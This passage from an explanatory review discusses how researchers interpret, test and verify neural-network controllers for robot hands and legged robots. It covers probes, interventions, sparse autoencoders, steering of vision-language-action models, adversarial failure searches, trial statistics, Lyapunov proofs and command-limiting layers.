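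A method called integrated gradients avoids this. It follows a straight path from a baseline input, usually zero, to the actual input, averages the slope of the output along the way, and multiplies by the distance. Here the slope is 2 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest:

attribution = (2 − 0) × (¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0) = 1

The attribution equals the whole command, as it should, but it depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a tilt of 0.5, the slope is zero along the whole path, so the attribution is zero.

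Suppose two units inside a robot hand's controller have activities a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 when the hand holds a large block, and a = 0.3 and b = 0.8 when it holds a small one. A probe could then be the rule that the block is large whenever a − b is positive. In practice, researchers fit probes to many recordings and test them on new ones.

Suppose two controllers both contain these units. In one, the grip force is 4 + 2(a − b) newtons, which gives 5.4 for the large block and 3.0 for the small one. In the other, the grip force depends on a different unit. The probe works equally well on both. If an experimenter forces a and b to their small-block values while the hand holds the large block, the first controller's grip force drops from 5.4 to 3.0 newtons, while the second's doesn't change.

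Only the intervention shows that the first controller uses the information the probe found. Attribution measures an effect on the output, but it usually starts from the sensor inputs and doesn't identify which internal quantity carries the effect. Interventions can also mislead, because forcing a network into a state it never normally enters may disturb the robot regardless of what that state represents. A good experiment therefore compares the intervention with random changes of the same size.

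### Which sensors a walking robot relies on

In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained policies for a simulated A1, the four-legged robot from the energy experiments, to get up after a fall, trot and bound. Each policy received nine kinds of sensor signal, 64 numbers in all. The team used integrated gradients to calculate how much each number contributed to the joint commands at every step.

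Four of the nine signals accounted for about 80 per cent of the total: the joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocities. Foot contact, foot positions, joint speeds, joint torques and the body's position made up the rest. The same four signals ranked highest when the team trained the robot to trot and bound on rough ground or at different stepping rates. Their order changed during a movement, though. The direction of gravity mattered most while the fallen robot was rolling over, and the joint positions mattered most once it was standing.

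The team then trained new policies on fewer signals. Policies that received only the leading signals for their skill achieved 93.7 to 99.1 per cent of the score of policies that received all nine. With only the five low-ranked signals, the trotting policy reached 11.7 per cent of the full policy's forward speed and the bounding policy 5.9 per cent.

This is useful for choosing sensors but less informative about the original networks. A retrained policy is a different controller, so its success shows only that the four signals contain enough information for the task. The comparison is also confounded, because the policies with fewer signals began their training episodes from specially designed poses, while the full policies began from random ones.

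The ranking of signals can differ greatly from what a task requires. In getting up from a fall, one policy trained only on the five low-ranked signals recovered about as well as the other policies, although training succeeded much less often. The signals overlap, so a network can rely on one when another would have worked. Joint angles and foot positions, for example, both describe the same leg.

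Foot contact probably ranked low for a similar reason. The trotting and bounding policies also received a clock signal that marked their progress through the stride. Yu and colleagues left the clock out of the main ranking, but when included, it accounted for 28 per cent of the importance in trotting and 38 per cent in bounding, more than any sensor signal. Its influence peaked when feet were landing or lifting off. Because the clock already indicates when a foot should land, the contact signal adds little, at least on firm ground. Contact might rank much higher on mud or without the clock.

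Integrated gradients may also overstate the importance of the gravity signal, because it compares the signal with a baseline of zero. The signal is a vector whose length is always 1, so it can never be zero, and it hardly changes while the robot trots upright.

Experiments that compare sensors on real hands also have to keep other conditions equal. *No Eyes, No Problem* (2026) examines what touch contributes when a Shadow robot hand rolls two heavy Baoding balls around each other in its palm without vision. Each policy had ten trials on the physical hand. The policy with only joint sensing used a command-rate setting of 0.65 and the others used 0.53, so a difference in performance between it and the others could come partly from how quickly the commands were allowed to change.

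### The size of Dactyl's block

Dactyl's policy is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The block's size varied between training episodes and was not one of the policy's inputs. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that, after five seconds of simulated handling, they could use the internal state to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average with 80 per cent accuracy. Guessing would be right about half the time.

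The blocks were at most 5 per cent larger or smaller than average, so 80 per cent accuracy meant distinguishing small differences in size. If the state contained an estimate of the size with normally distributed errors, that accuracy would correspond to a typical error of about 2.6 per cent, or 1.3 mm on a 5 cm block.

The result shows that the network contains information about the block's size after a few seconds, though the policy was never directly rewarded for encoding it. The network needs this information to adapt its grip to the block. But the result doesn't show that the fingers move differently because of it, since the network could resemble the second toy controller. Nor does it prove that the network remembered anything, because some of the size information may come from the current input. The policy receives the positions of the fingertips at every step, and fingertips on opposite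 sides of a larger block are further apart. Training the same probe on the current input alone would measure how much of the information is available there.

Tests on the physical hand give some evidence that memory matters. Two policies without memory had medians of 3.5 and 3 consecutive rotations, compared with 13 for the main policy, and often got stuck until time ran out. In a simulator without randomisation, policies with and without memory did equally well. Memory therefore helped only when the simulator's properties varied, as one would expect if the policy uses memory to infer what the hand is holding.

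Another explanation also fits these results. The randomised simulator also added sensor noise and delays, and a network with memory can average out noise without learning anything about the block. The team also tested the policies at different times, as with the locked wrist.

### Erasing the memory of the Rubik's Cube hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), from OpenAI's next hand project, describes a policy for the same kind of hand, again with an LSTM memory. The team trained it with a method that widened the simulator's ranges of friction, size and other properties as the policy improved. To test whether the policy used its memory to adapt, they intervened on it directly. In 10,000 simulated trials, the hand had to flip the cube 50 times, and the team erased the memory after the 10th and 30th flips.

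The first flip of a trial averaged roughly 5.6 seconds, and later ones settled at about 4. Just after the team erased the policy's memory, the time per flip jumped, then fell again over the following flips. The cube, the hand and the friction were the same before and after, so the loss of memory must have caused the delay. The team calculated these times only from trials that reached all 50 flips, so that harder cubes would not drop out of the averages and make the policy appear to improve.

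In other trials, the team left the memory intact and abruptly changed the simulator's properties. This caused more failures than erasing the memory did, probably because the policy kept acting on what it had learned about the old conditions. When the team disabled a random joint partway through a trial, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined. Performance never quite reached the level seen in trials where the joint was disabled from the start.

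The reset shows that the policy uses its memory, but it erases everything at once, including any record of the cube's size, the friction, and the movement in progress, so it doesn't show what the memory contained. The team used probes to find out.

Each probe was a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units. It used the memory state to predict whether one property of the simulator was above or below its average. At the start of a trial, the probes did little better than guessing. Within seconds, accuracy for the cube's size passed 80 per cent. For its mass, accuracy stayed between about 50 and 60 per cent, although the mass ranged from 36 to 158 grams. A policy that turned a plain block retained more information about mass. The team suggests that this policy needed the information because it tossed the block, whereas the Rubik's policy flipped the cube more deliberately. That explanation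 is plausible, but the team proposed it after seeing the result. A low score doesn't prove the information is missing, because the network may store it in a form that such a small probe can't read.

Policies trained on a wider range of conditions contained more information about size. For four block-turning policies with increasing randomisation, the probe's accuracy was 68, 75, 79 and 83 per cent. Training time also rose across the first three, from 0.64 to 13.76 days, so randomisation may not be the only cause.

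The data don't fully support one of the paper's conclusions. The team also trained a probe to predict which of eight equal ranges contained the cube's size. Guessing leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. During a trial this fell to about 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely ranges, and then stopped falling. The paper concludes that the policies store only as much information as they need to act optimally. But the team trained this probe only on memory states from 4.8 seconds into a trial. Its predictions may have stopped improving because its training data included no later states, or because the probe was too simple.

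These experiments could help predict when the hand will drop the cube. On the real robot, the team noticed that drops seemed more likely early in a trial and after the hand had been stuck on a difficult face for a while. In both situations, the memory would contain little recent information about how the cube moves when flipped. The team didn't count these drops, so the pattern hasn't been measured.

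### How many patterns a learned hand needs

In *Acquiring musculoskeletal skills with curriculum-based reinforcement learning*, Chiappa, Tano and colleagues (2024) intervened instead on the network's output commands. They trained a recurrent network to rotate two Baoding balls in the palm of a simulated human hand with 39 muscles. The policy won the first MyoChallenge, a 2022 competition in controlling simulated bodies with muscles. According to the weights the team released, training went through 32 curriculum steps.

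Studies of human hands often look for synergies, patterns in which many joints or muscles act together. The usual method finds the pattern that accounts for the most variation in the recordings, then the one that accounts for most of what is left, and so on. The method found a small number of patterns in the learned hand's movements, as it does in people's, although nothing in training had favoured having few.

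Chiappa and colleagues found that more patterns contributed to performance than the synergy analysis suggested, so a designer cannot assume that the controller is simple or that the remaining patterns can be ignored. They tested this by switching off parts of the control signal while the hand was working, a method they call control subspace inactivation.

Both findings can be true, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one pattern swings the fingers back and forth with a size of 10, and another makes small corrections with a size of 1. Variance grows with the square of the size, so the swings account for 100/101 of the variation, or about 99 per cent. If the corrections keep the balls from rolling off the palm, removing them ends the trial, even though they account for only about 1 per cent of the variation.

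This may help explain why some surrogates looked accurate but couldn't control a robot. Variation measures the size of a movement, and even a small movement can matter a great deal to an object balanced on the fingers. That is also a reason to be cautious about limiting a hand to a few patterns taken from recordings, at least when the object is free to roll.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only quantities that researchers think to look for. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to search for quantities without specifying them in advance. It represents each snapshot of a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large set.

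If x is the activity, the sum is

x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ,

where each u is the fixed direction of one feature, each α is how strongly that feature is on (never less than zero), and b is a constant. Usually there are more features than units in the layer. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule that calculates each α from x, to minimise

the squared error of the reconstruction + λ × (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ).

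The second part makes it costly to turn features on. A larger λ leaves fewer of them on at once.

A layer with two units can represent three features by using three directions spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit responds to all three features, so its activity is hard to interpret on its own. The second feature alone, at strength 2, produces the layer activity (−1, 1.73). So do all three features at strengths 1, 3 and 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The strengths add up to 2 in the first solution and 5 in the second, so the penalty on total strength selects the first, which has only one feature on.

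The method works only if few quantities are present at the same time. The features it finds are unlabeled, so a researcher has to work out what each one represents and then test whether the network uses it.

### Steering large robot policies

Most research of this kind on robots is about vision-language-action models, large networks that take in camera images and an instruction in words and output movements. Developers start with a model trained on images and text, then train it mostly to imitate recorded expert demonstrations, usually with little or no trial and error.

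In *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues steered two such models. They used single units in the models' feed-forward layers rather than sparse autoencoders, because sparse autoencoders need large amounts of recorded activity. Each unit adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, and comparing that vector with the model's vocabulary shows which words it makes more likely. The team selected units whose top words related to "fast", "slow" or "up", and held their activity at a chosen value while the robot worked.

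In simulated tests of OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on ten tasks with ten runs each, holding the "fast" units on made the robot's gripper move 27.7 per cent further on average than holding the "slow" units on. All ten comparisons between matched settings were statistically significant, but the effect sizes ranged from slightly negative to large, so the units are not a dependable speed control. Turning on the "up" units in the early layers alone barely moved the gripper, while turning them on in the late layers had nearly as much effect as using every layer.

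In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered without needing to name what the internal activity represented. For each task, they trained simple classifiers to separate the internal activity of successful runs from that of failed ones, then pushed the activity along the direction a classifier had found. Over 15 simulated tasks, the average success rate of a model called π₀.₅ rose from 44.4 to 66.2 per cent. The team had picked tasks on which the model already succeeded between about 10 and 85 per cent of the time, so the method seems to make an existing ability more reliable.

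Lei and colleagues could not tell in advance which way to push. On some tasks, pushing towards what the classifier associated with failure helped. They point out that a direction that predicts the outcome may not cause it, so they tried one direction and switched if performance steadily fell.

### Detecting failures from named features

Ahmed and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on three vision-language-action models and used the features to watch for failures. They began with a fixed list of concepts, such as "the gripper is near the bowl" and "the gripper closes next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true nearly every time the feature was active, and they kept the name only if this was also true at least nine times out of ten in new episodes. No features passed when they trained an autoencoder on an OpenVLA network with untrained weights, so the names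 reflect something the model learned.

They then kept individual features switched on while the robot ran in simulation. With OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. Keeping random features on barely moved the arm.

With π₀.₅, the arm moved along the named axis but in the wrong direction. Keeping the feature named for movement in the positive x direction switched on cut the share of steps with that movement from 36 to 6 per cent. With random features, the share was 48 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name is still correct and that the model encodes its decisions in an inverted form. Whether or not they are right, an engineer who relied on the name to correct the robot would have made the error worse. Every test based on observation had supported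 the name, and the problem appeared only when the feature was switched on.

One failure detector uses a simple formula to score how unusual the recent pattern of named features is. The table compares it with a monitor that uses all of the layer's activity. Each figure is the chance that a failed episode scores higher than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model and task | All activity | Named features |
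|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, object tasks (simulation) | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks (simulation) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π₀.₅, four tasks (simulation) | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| LingBot-VLA, ringing a bell (simulation) | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| π₀.₅, pot and lid (real robot) | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π₀.₅, stacking cups (real robot) | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Restricting the monitor to readable features reduced its accuracy only slightly. On π₀.₅ in simulation, it also cut false alarms from 6 to 3 per cent of successful episodes. The results on the real robot are too uncertain to rule out that the monitor did no better than guessing. Operators stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, so the monitor had little data on them.

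Explaining failures was much harder than detecting them. A language model used the record of features to write short diagnoses, which named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. On the real robot, the diagnoses were right for 3 of the 8 pot-and-lid failures that the team could score. Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts, which didn't cover enough stages of the tasks.

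Researchers also disagree about how general such features are. Ahmed and colleagues cite Swann and others (2026), who found that most features in these models were memorised, active only in a narrow set of episodes, and classed at most one in ten as general. Ahmed and colleagues attribute that result to averaging all of the model's activity at each moment before fitting the autoencoder, whereas their own method keeps the parts separate.

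### Small controllers trained by trial and error

These findings may not hold for a small controller trained from scratch. OpenVLA has about 19,000 times as many parameters as the crawling hand's policy, and it learned from human demonstrations. It may represent "close the gripper" as a distinct event partly because demonstrators reach, then grasp, then lift. A controller that learned to turn a block without demonstrations may have no internal quantity that matches any description a person would think of. Häon and colleagues' method can't be used on a network that has never processed language, because such a network has no vocabulary to compare its units with.

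The interventions on the two RL-trained hands are coarser than those on the large models. One erased the network's whole memory, and the other removed patterns from the commands. Neither held a single quantity, such as the size of the block, at a false value to see how the fingers responded. Such a test could start from the probes on the Rubik's Cube hand, which already show where the size can be read.

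A small controller should be easier to study in some respects. Ahmed and colleagues found, without using an autoencoder, that some single units in the parts of LingBot-VLA and π₀.₅ that produce movements matched a direction of motion. Superposition may also be weaker, because the crawling hand's first layer has more units than inputs and can represent each input separately, although the later, smaller layers lack the room to do so.

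Häon and colleagues avoided autoencoders because they had too few recordings, which would hardly be a problem here either. With 4,096 simulated hands running at 50 steps a second, each simulated second yields over 200,000 snapshots of the network's activity, along with the exact friction, forces and contacts at every step. The simulator can also return a hand to exactly the same state and run it again with one internal signal changed, which no one can do with a physical robot.

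## How well can tests and proofs bound what the controller will do?

Designers can test a controller without understanding its network. They can count how often it succeeds, search for conditions that make it fail, or try to prove that it stays within certain limits. Much of this work takes place in simulation, so its value depends on how closely the simulated robot matches the real one.

### From simulation to hardware

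Dactyl's main policy completed a median of 50 rotations across 100 trials in simulation, but only 13 across ten trials on hardware. Andrychowicz and colleagues ended each trial when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or completed 50 rotations.

The gap between simulation and hardware looks smaller when measured per rotation. Nine of the ten hardware trials ended in failure, and the other reached the limit of 50 rotations. The hand completed 188 rotations in total, so it failed at about 4.6 per cent of its attempts. If every rotation carries the same risk, the simulated average of 43.4 rotations per trial corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.6 per cent. The success rates are then 99.4 per cent in simulation and 95.4 per cent on hardware, which look close even though the real hand failed about eight times as often.

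The simulator left out some causes of failure, such as the screw hole that sometimes caught the block. When the team tried a sphere, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. They suggest this may be because they had not randomised the properties that govern rolling.

To find out which randomisations mattered, the team trained five policies and alternated their hardware trials, in case the robot changed during the tests. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a median. Each trial has an even chance of falling below the true median, so there is about a 98 per cent chance that the true median lies between the second-lowest and second-highest results:

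| Training | Median rotations on hardware | Plausible range for the true median |
|---|---|---|
| All randomisations | 13 | 4 to 41 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 6 to 35 |
| No variation in friction, mass and similar properties | 2 | 2 to 7 |
| No delays, motor slack, lost markers or random forces | 2 | 0 to 7 |
| No randomisation | 0 | 0 to 2 |

The trials can't show whether adding sensor noise helped when a precise motion-capture system tracked the block. When cameras tracked it, the median was 11.5 with the noise and 3.5 without it.

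Recent hardware results are sometimes closer to simulation. For the peg task, Lee and colleagues trained policies that use two cameras by having them copy policies that receive exact information from the simulator. With the four-fingered hand, the camera policies inserted a star-shaped peg in 65.2 per cent of simulated attempts and in five out of ten real ones. For a harder peg with one square and one round leg, the results were 46.7 per cent and three out of ten. The copied policies had succeeded in 85 per cent of simulated attempts across the two pegs, so switching to cameras seems to have lowered the success rate more than moving to the real robot did.

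Simulation can closely match hardware results for one policy and still be an unreliable way to choose between policies. Lee and colleagues also trained camera policies in one stage instead of two. The two-stage policies did only about 10 per cent better in simulation, but on hardware they succeeded in eight of 20 attempts and the one-stage policies in none.

Simulated and real tests can also have similar success rates but different causes of failure. The crawling hand got back on its fingertips after 28 of 32 simulated falls (88 per cent) and 21 of 25 real ones (84 per cent). In the simulated failures, Kazemipour and colleagues found that the program that detects an upright hand had not triggered within 20 seconds. In the real ones, the fingers caught on one another, a problem that a designer who studied only the simulated failures would have missed.

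Researchers are still looking for better ways to represent what simulators leave out. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) trains a full-sized humanoid, TOCABI, while a second network disturbs its joint torques. The second network's weights are redrawn at random for every episode, and its disturbances depend on the robot's state. They can therefore imitate errors that change with posture or speed, which a single random value for friction or mass can't do.

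### What a count of successes can establish

The crawling hand recovered from 21 of 25 falls, an observed rate of 84 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 64 to 95 per cent. The interval is this wide because a hand with a true rate of 64 per cent would still recover 21 or more times in about one in 40 sets of 25 falls, and a hand with a true rate of 95 per cent would recover 21 or fewer times about as rarely.

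Much higher reliability takes many more trials to demonstrate. Suppose a designer wants to show that a robot succeeds at least 99.9 per cent of the time. A robot that only just falls short of this would pass n trials in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, that probability has to be at most 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

So the designer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4,700. At one minute each, 3,000 trials take 50 hours, which is feasible for a sturdy robot. Dactyl's hand broke often enough to interrupt much shorter tests, and repairs often changed it, so 3,000 trials might not all have tested quite the same robot.

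These calculations also assume that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the robot will meet. The crawling hand recovered from 11 of 14 falls on its thumb side and 10 of 11 on its wrist side. The difference could easily be chance. If it is real, the overall recovery rate depends on how often the hand falls on each side, and the experimenters chose those proportions in the tests.

A rare condition can cause most of a controller's failures. Suppose a legged robot falls on 0.1 per cent of its walks over dry floors and on half of its walks over wet ones, and that 2 per cent of its walks are over wet floors. Its overall failure rate is about 1.1 per cent, 11 times what a test on dry floors would show. More dry-floor trials would give a more precise estimate of the 0.1 per cent rate, but would not reveal the higher overall rate.

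### Searching for failures

Designers can look for failures deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up in random trials. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second policy, called an adversary, to make a four-legged ANYmal robot fall. The adversary observes the robot and chooses disturbances at every step. While the robot stays up, the adversary's reward is

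r = −1 + 0.1g + 0.05(ωₓ² + ω_y²) + 5 Σ max(0, |τⱼ|/τⱼ,limit − 1).

The −1 penalizes the adversary for leaving the robot standing, and the other terms give partial credit for progress. The value g rises from −1 towards 1 as the robot tips over, the ω terms measure how fast the body rocks, and the last term measures how far the joint torques τ exceed their limits. Reversing the robot's own reward didn't work. That reward mostly measured how well the robot walked, so the adversary learned to make the robot walk badly without falling.

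The team first attacked a simple policy that walked forwards on flat ground in simulation. Four standard tests, including a constant push, repeated pushes and a sudden impact, applied forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis and caused no falls in 1,000 trials. By the earlier calculation, that is enough to claim 99.7 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence. But the adversary, using the same maximum force, made the robot fall every time.

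These two results are compatible. The clean trials show that random pushes rarely cause a fall, while the adversary found sequences of equally weak pushes that do. Its search doesn't show how often such sequences would occur by chance.

People were much worse at finding these sequences. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to knock over the simulated robot, using joysticks to push and steer it. Three succeeded, and the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0 to 11.5 seconds. An adversary limited to similar information and five commands a second knocked it over in 1.4 seconds.

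The researchers then attacked a much stronger policy, which had helped win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in caves and tunnels. The adversary could change the commanded speed and turning rate, falsify the robot's estimate of its tilt and heading by up to 3 degrees, and push on the feet with up to 15 newtons. The adversary failed with any one of these alone but succeeded with any two. Using commands and false orientation together, it destabilised the robot both in simulation and on the real machine, where the researchers stopped the test just before the robot fell. When the orientation error was limited to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up both in simulation and on the real machine.

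The 3-degree error is realistic in size, since the robot's real estimates were wrong by almost that much on flat indoor ground. Its timing is less realistic, because ordinary sensor errors don't occur in the most damaging sequence or in coordination with the operator's commands.

Designers can train a policy against the attacks they find. Shi and colleagues continued training the strong policy, with a 5 per cent chance that the adversary would replace the random disturbances. New adversaries then failed to make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of 5 degrees. The retrained policy also kept the robot balanced on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the robot had quickly lost its balance under the original policy. It followed commands about as accurately as before. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies selective adversarial training to the motion skills of humanoids.

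A search that finds no failure is weaker evidence than one that does. In an earlier experiment, the team let the adversary push the simple robot from only one side and trained the robot to resist. A new adversary that could push from either side then knocked the robot over, mostly by pushing from the side it hadn't trained against. Each search also tends to settle on a single method of attack, so several searches with different seeds and rewards are more convincing than one long search.

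### Bounding a network's output

A proof covers every input in a range, including those no test or search has tried. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each input with the lowest and highest values it could take and calculates the resulting bounds at each layer of the network.

A unit might compute ReLU(2x − y), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If x and y each lie between −0.1 and 0.1, then 2x lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and 2x − y lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The output after the ReLU therefore lies between 0 and 0.3. This upper bound is as tight as possible, because x = 0.1 and y = −0.1 produce exactly 0.3.

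The bounds become loose when units share inputs. If a second unit computes ReLU(2x + y), which also lies in [0, 0.3], and the next layer subtracts it from the first, interval arithmetic gives [−0.3, 0.3] for the difference. But the first unit can reach 0.3 only when x is 0.1 and y is −0.1, and the second is then 0.1, so the difference is 0.2. The true range is [−0.2, 0.2]. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent even though both depend on the same x and y, and this can loosen the bounds again at every layer.

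Better methods keep each bound as a formula in the inputs and split the input range into pieces. When x is positive and y is negative, the first unit equals 2x − y and the second is at least 2x + y, so the first minus the second is at most −2y, which is at most 0.2. The difference is also at most 0.2 in the other three pieces, so 0.2 is a proven upper limit.

Splitting takes far more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving each input's range gives four pieces for two inputs and about 10¹¹⁸ for the crawling hand's 392. Practical programs split only where the bounds are too loose, which can greatly reduce the computation but doesn't remove the problem.

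Bounding one command is only the start, because each command changes the robot's next state. Suppose a robot starts within 0.1 of its target, and at every step the controller removes half of the remaining error:

x(next) = x + u, with u = −0.5x

Suppose the error x starts in [−0.1, 0.1] and the controller adds a correction u = −x/2 at each step, so the true error halves each time. A method that bounds x and u separately finds that u lies in [−0.05, 0.05], so the next error lies in [−0.15, 0.15]. After ten steps, the proven range is ±5.8, although the real error is at most 0.0001. A method that tracks how u depends on x finds the exact range in this example. With a large network and complicated physics, methods can track such dependencies only approximately, and the resulting overestimates accumulate with every step.

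### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function avoids following the robot step by step. It assigns a number V to every state, rather like the height of a ball rolling in a bowl. V must be zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(state), for some fixed κ between 0 and 1.

If this holds throughout a region that the robot can't leave, every motion that starts there ends at the target. For a system in which each step reduces the error x to 0.9x, V = x² works because each step reduces V to 0.81 of its previous value. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to the target, and a proof usually covers only part of it.

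Finding a Lyapunov function V for a neural network controller is difficult. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained the controller and V together. During training, they used a quick search to find states where V failed to fall, and adjusted both networks to remove these failures. A verification program called α,β-CROWN then checked the whole region by bounding and splitting. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using this program for control.

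Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in a fixed box of states, including states from which the controller might not be able to recover. For a drone, the quick search could always find violations of this requirement, so a proof was impossible. Yang and colleagues required V to fall only inside the region they wanted to certify, and also required proof that the robot would stay in the box.

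Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, extended the approach to continuous time, where the verifier has to bound rates of change as well as values. The table shows how the two teams' results depend on the number of values needed to describe the state:

| System | Treatment of time | Values in the state | What the team established | Verification time |
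|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Steps | 2 | Proof of stability | 33 seconds |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | Steps | 6 | Proof of stability | 1.1 hours |
| Similar drone with a distance sensor | Steps | 8, including estimation errors | Proof of stability | 8.9 hours |
| Pole on a cart | Continuous | 4 | Proof that it reaches a small region around the target | 21 hours |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | Continuous | 6 | Proof that it can't leave one set of states | 58 hours |
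| Drone moving in three dimensions | Continuous | 12 | Over a million successful simulated runs, but no proof | – |

The last row shows that a controller can succeed in every test run without being proven to work. Every sampled run of the 12-value drone reached its target, which by the earlier calculation puts the failure rate below about three in a million for starting states chosen the same way. But longer searches often still found states in which V didn't fall, so the team couldn't prove that the controller works from those states. It may still work from them, since a better V might exist.

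More recent work remains at about this scale. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller for a magnetically levitated iron ball whose state has three values. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a drone moving in a vertical plane, with a small network in place of its equations of motion to simplify the calculation. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) leaves larger systems to future work.

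*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) measures how the certified region shrinks as the number of values in the state grows, using a ring of simple linked systems. The region fills 86.88 per cent of the box of states considered when the state has two values, but only 0.85 per cent when it has eight. Part of this fall is due to geometry, since a ball that touches every side of its box fills 79 per cent of it in two dimensions and only 1.6 per cent in eight. Even so, a robot that starts at a random point in the eight-dimensional box will probably start outside the certified region.

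A robot hand has many more state variables than any of these systems. The crawling hand has 20 joint angles, 20 joint speeds and 12 values for the position and motion of its palm, plus the past readings that its policy uses. The teams also trained the controllers in these proofs to be provable. Finding a certificate for an existing policy such as Dactyl's would probably be harder, because its training did nothing to encourage a simple V.

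### Contact

The proof by Yang and colleagues assumes that a small change in the state causes only a small change in the next state. Contact can break this assumption. A fingertip that just misses the edge of a block keeps moving, while one that just catches it stops or slides.

Many simulators avoid sudden jumps by treating contact as a very stiff spring, but this makes the bounds wide. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, an uncertainty of 1 mm in a fingertip's height leaves the contact force anywhere between 0 and 10 newtons. The whole crawling hand weighs about 8 newtons, so a verifier would have to cover both the case where the finger carries nothing and the case where it pushes hard enough to lift the hand.

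Splitting the problem by type of contact helps but creates many cases. Each fingertip can be in the air, gripping the surface or sliding on it, so five fingertips have 3⁵ = 243 combinations at every step. Halm and Posa showed that when several contacts happen almost together, their order can change the outcome. V would then have to fall for every outcome the physics allows.

Turning a block and walking also have no final resting state for V to lead to. A designer could instead try to prove that the robot never leaves a set of safe states, such as those in which the hand still holds the block. Li and colleagues obtained this kind of result for the six-value drone. For the hand, such a proof would rule out drops, but only in the model. If the simulated hand had no screw holes, the proof would not cover a block that catches in one on the real hand.

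### Limiting the commands

Some limits are easy to prove because they don't depend on the network. At each step, the crawling hand's controller changes each joint's target by 0.06 radians times the tanh of a network output. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no network can move a target by more than 0.06 radians per step, or 0.3 radians (17 degrees) in a tenth of a second. The controller also keeps every target within the joint's range, and a separate program monitors the hand's tilt, communications and electrical limits.

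Lee and colleagues placed a more elaborate layer, called a geometric fabric, between the policy and the robot. The policy proposes a target for every joint. The fabric combines the pull towards those targets with forces that push joints away from their limits and parts of the robot away from obstacles and each other:

M q̈ + f + f_π(a) = 0

Here q̈ is the joint acceleration, f_π(a) is the force from the policy's action, f contains the fabric's own forces, and M sets the weight of each influence. The joint acceleration is therefore a weighted average of the accelerations that the different parts would produce on their own.

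A made-up example with one joint shows how the fabric overrides the policy. Suppose the policy outputs an acceleration of +10 towards the joint's limit, with a weight of 1, and the fabric outputs −5, away from it. When 10 per cent of the joint's range remains, the fabric's weight is also 1, and the joint accelerates at (10 − 5)/2 = +2.5. The fabric's weight grows with the inverse square of the remaining distance, so at 1 per cent it is 100. The acceleration is then (10 − 500)/101, or about −4.9, so the joint slows down even though the policy still outputs +10.

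The fabric represents the arm and hand as 31 spheres and pushes them away from nearby obstacles to avoid collisions. It also limits the acceleration of each joint, to 22.5 radians per second squared for the joints of the four-fingered hand. The same fabric runs in simulation and on the robot, so the policy learns under the limits it will later face. But the weights of the repelling forces have a maximum, so the protection depends on how the designers tune them as well as on the equations.

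The fabric does not determine which grasp the policy chooses. Earlier systems of this kind restricted the hand to postures that could be described by five numbers, which ruled out many odd grips along with much useful finger movement. Lee and colleagues let the policy control every joint. A grip between the index and little fingers can stay within all the joint limits, avoid every forbidden collision, and still earn the insertion reward.

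The layer can't prevent ordinary mistakes either, because a movement can be safe for the motors and still fail the task. On the five-fingered robot, the policy without touch sensing often reopened the hand after grasping the peg and dropped it. With touch sensing, the robot grasped and lifted the peg in all ten trials and inserted it in eight, compared with three insertions without touch sensing.

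A designer could add a rule that stops the robot when a failure detector, perhaps one that reads the network's internal features, gives a warning. Stopping is reasonable for a robot hand holding a peg above a table, but freezing a legged robot's joints mid-stride could make it fall.
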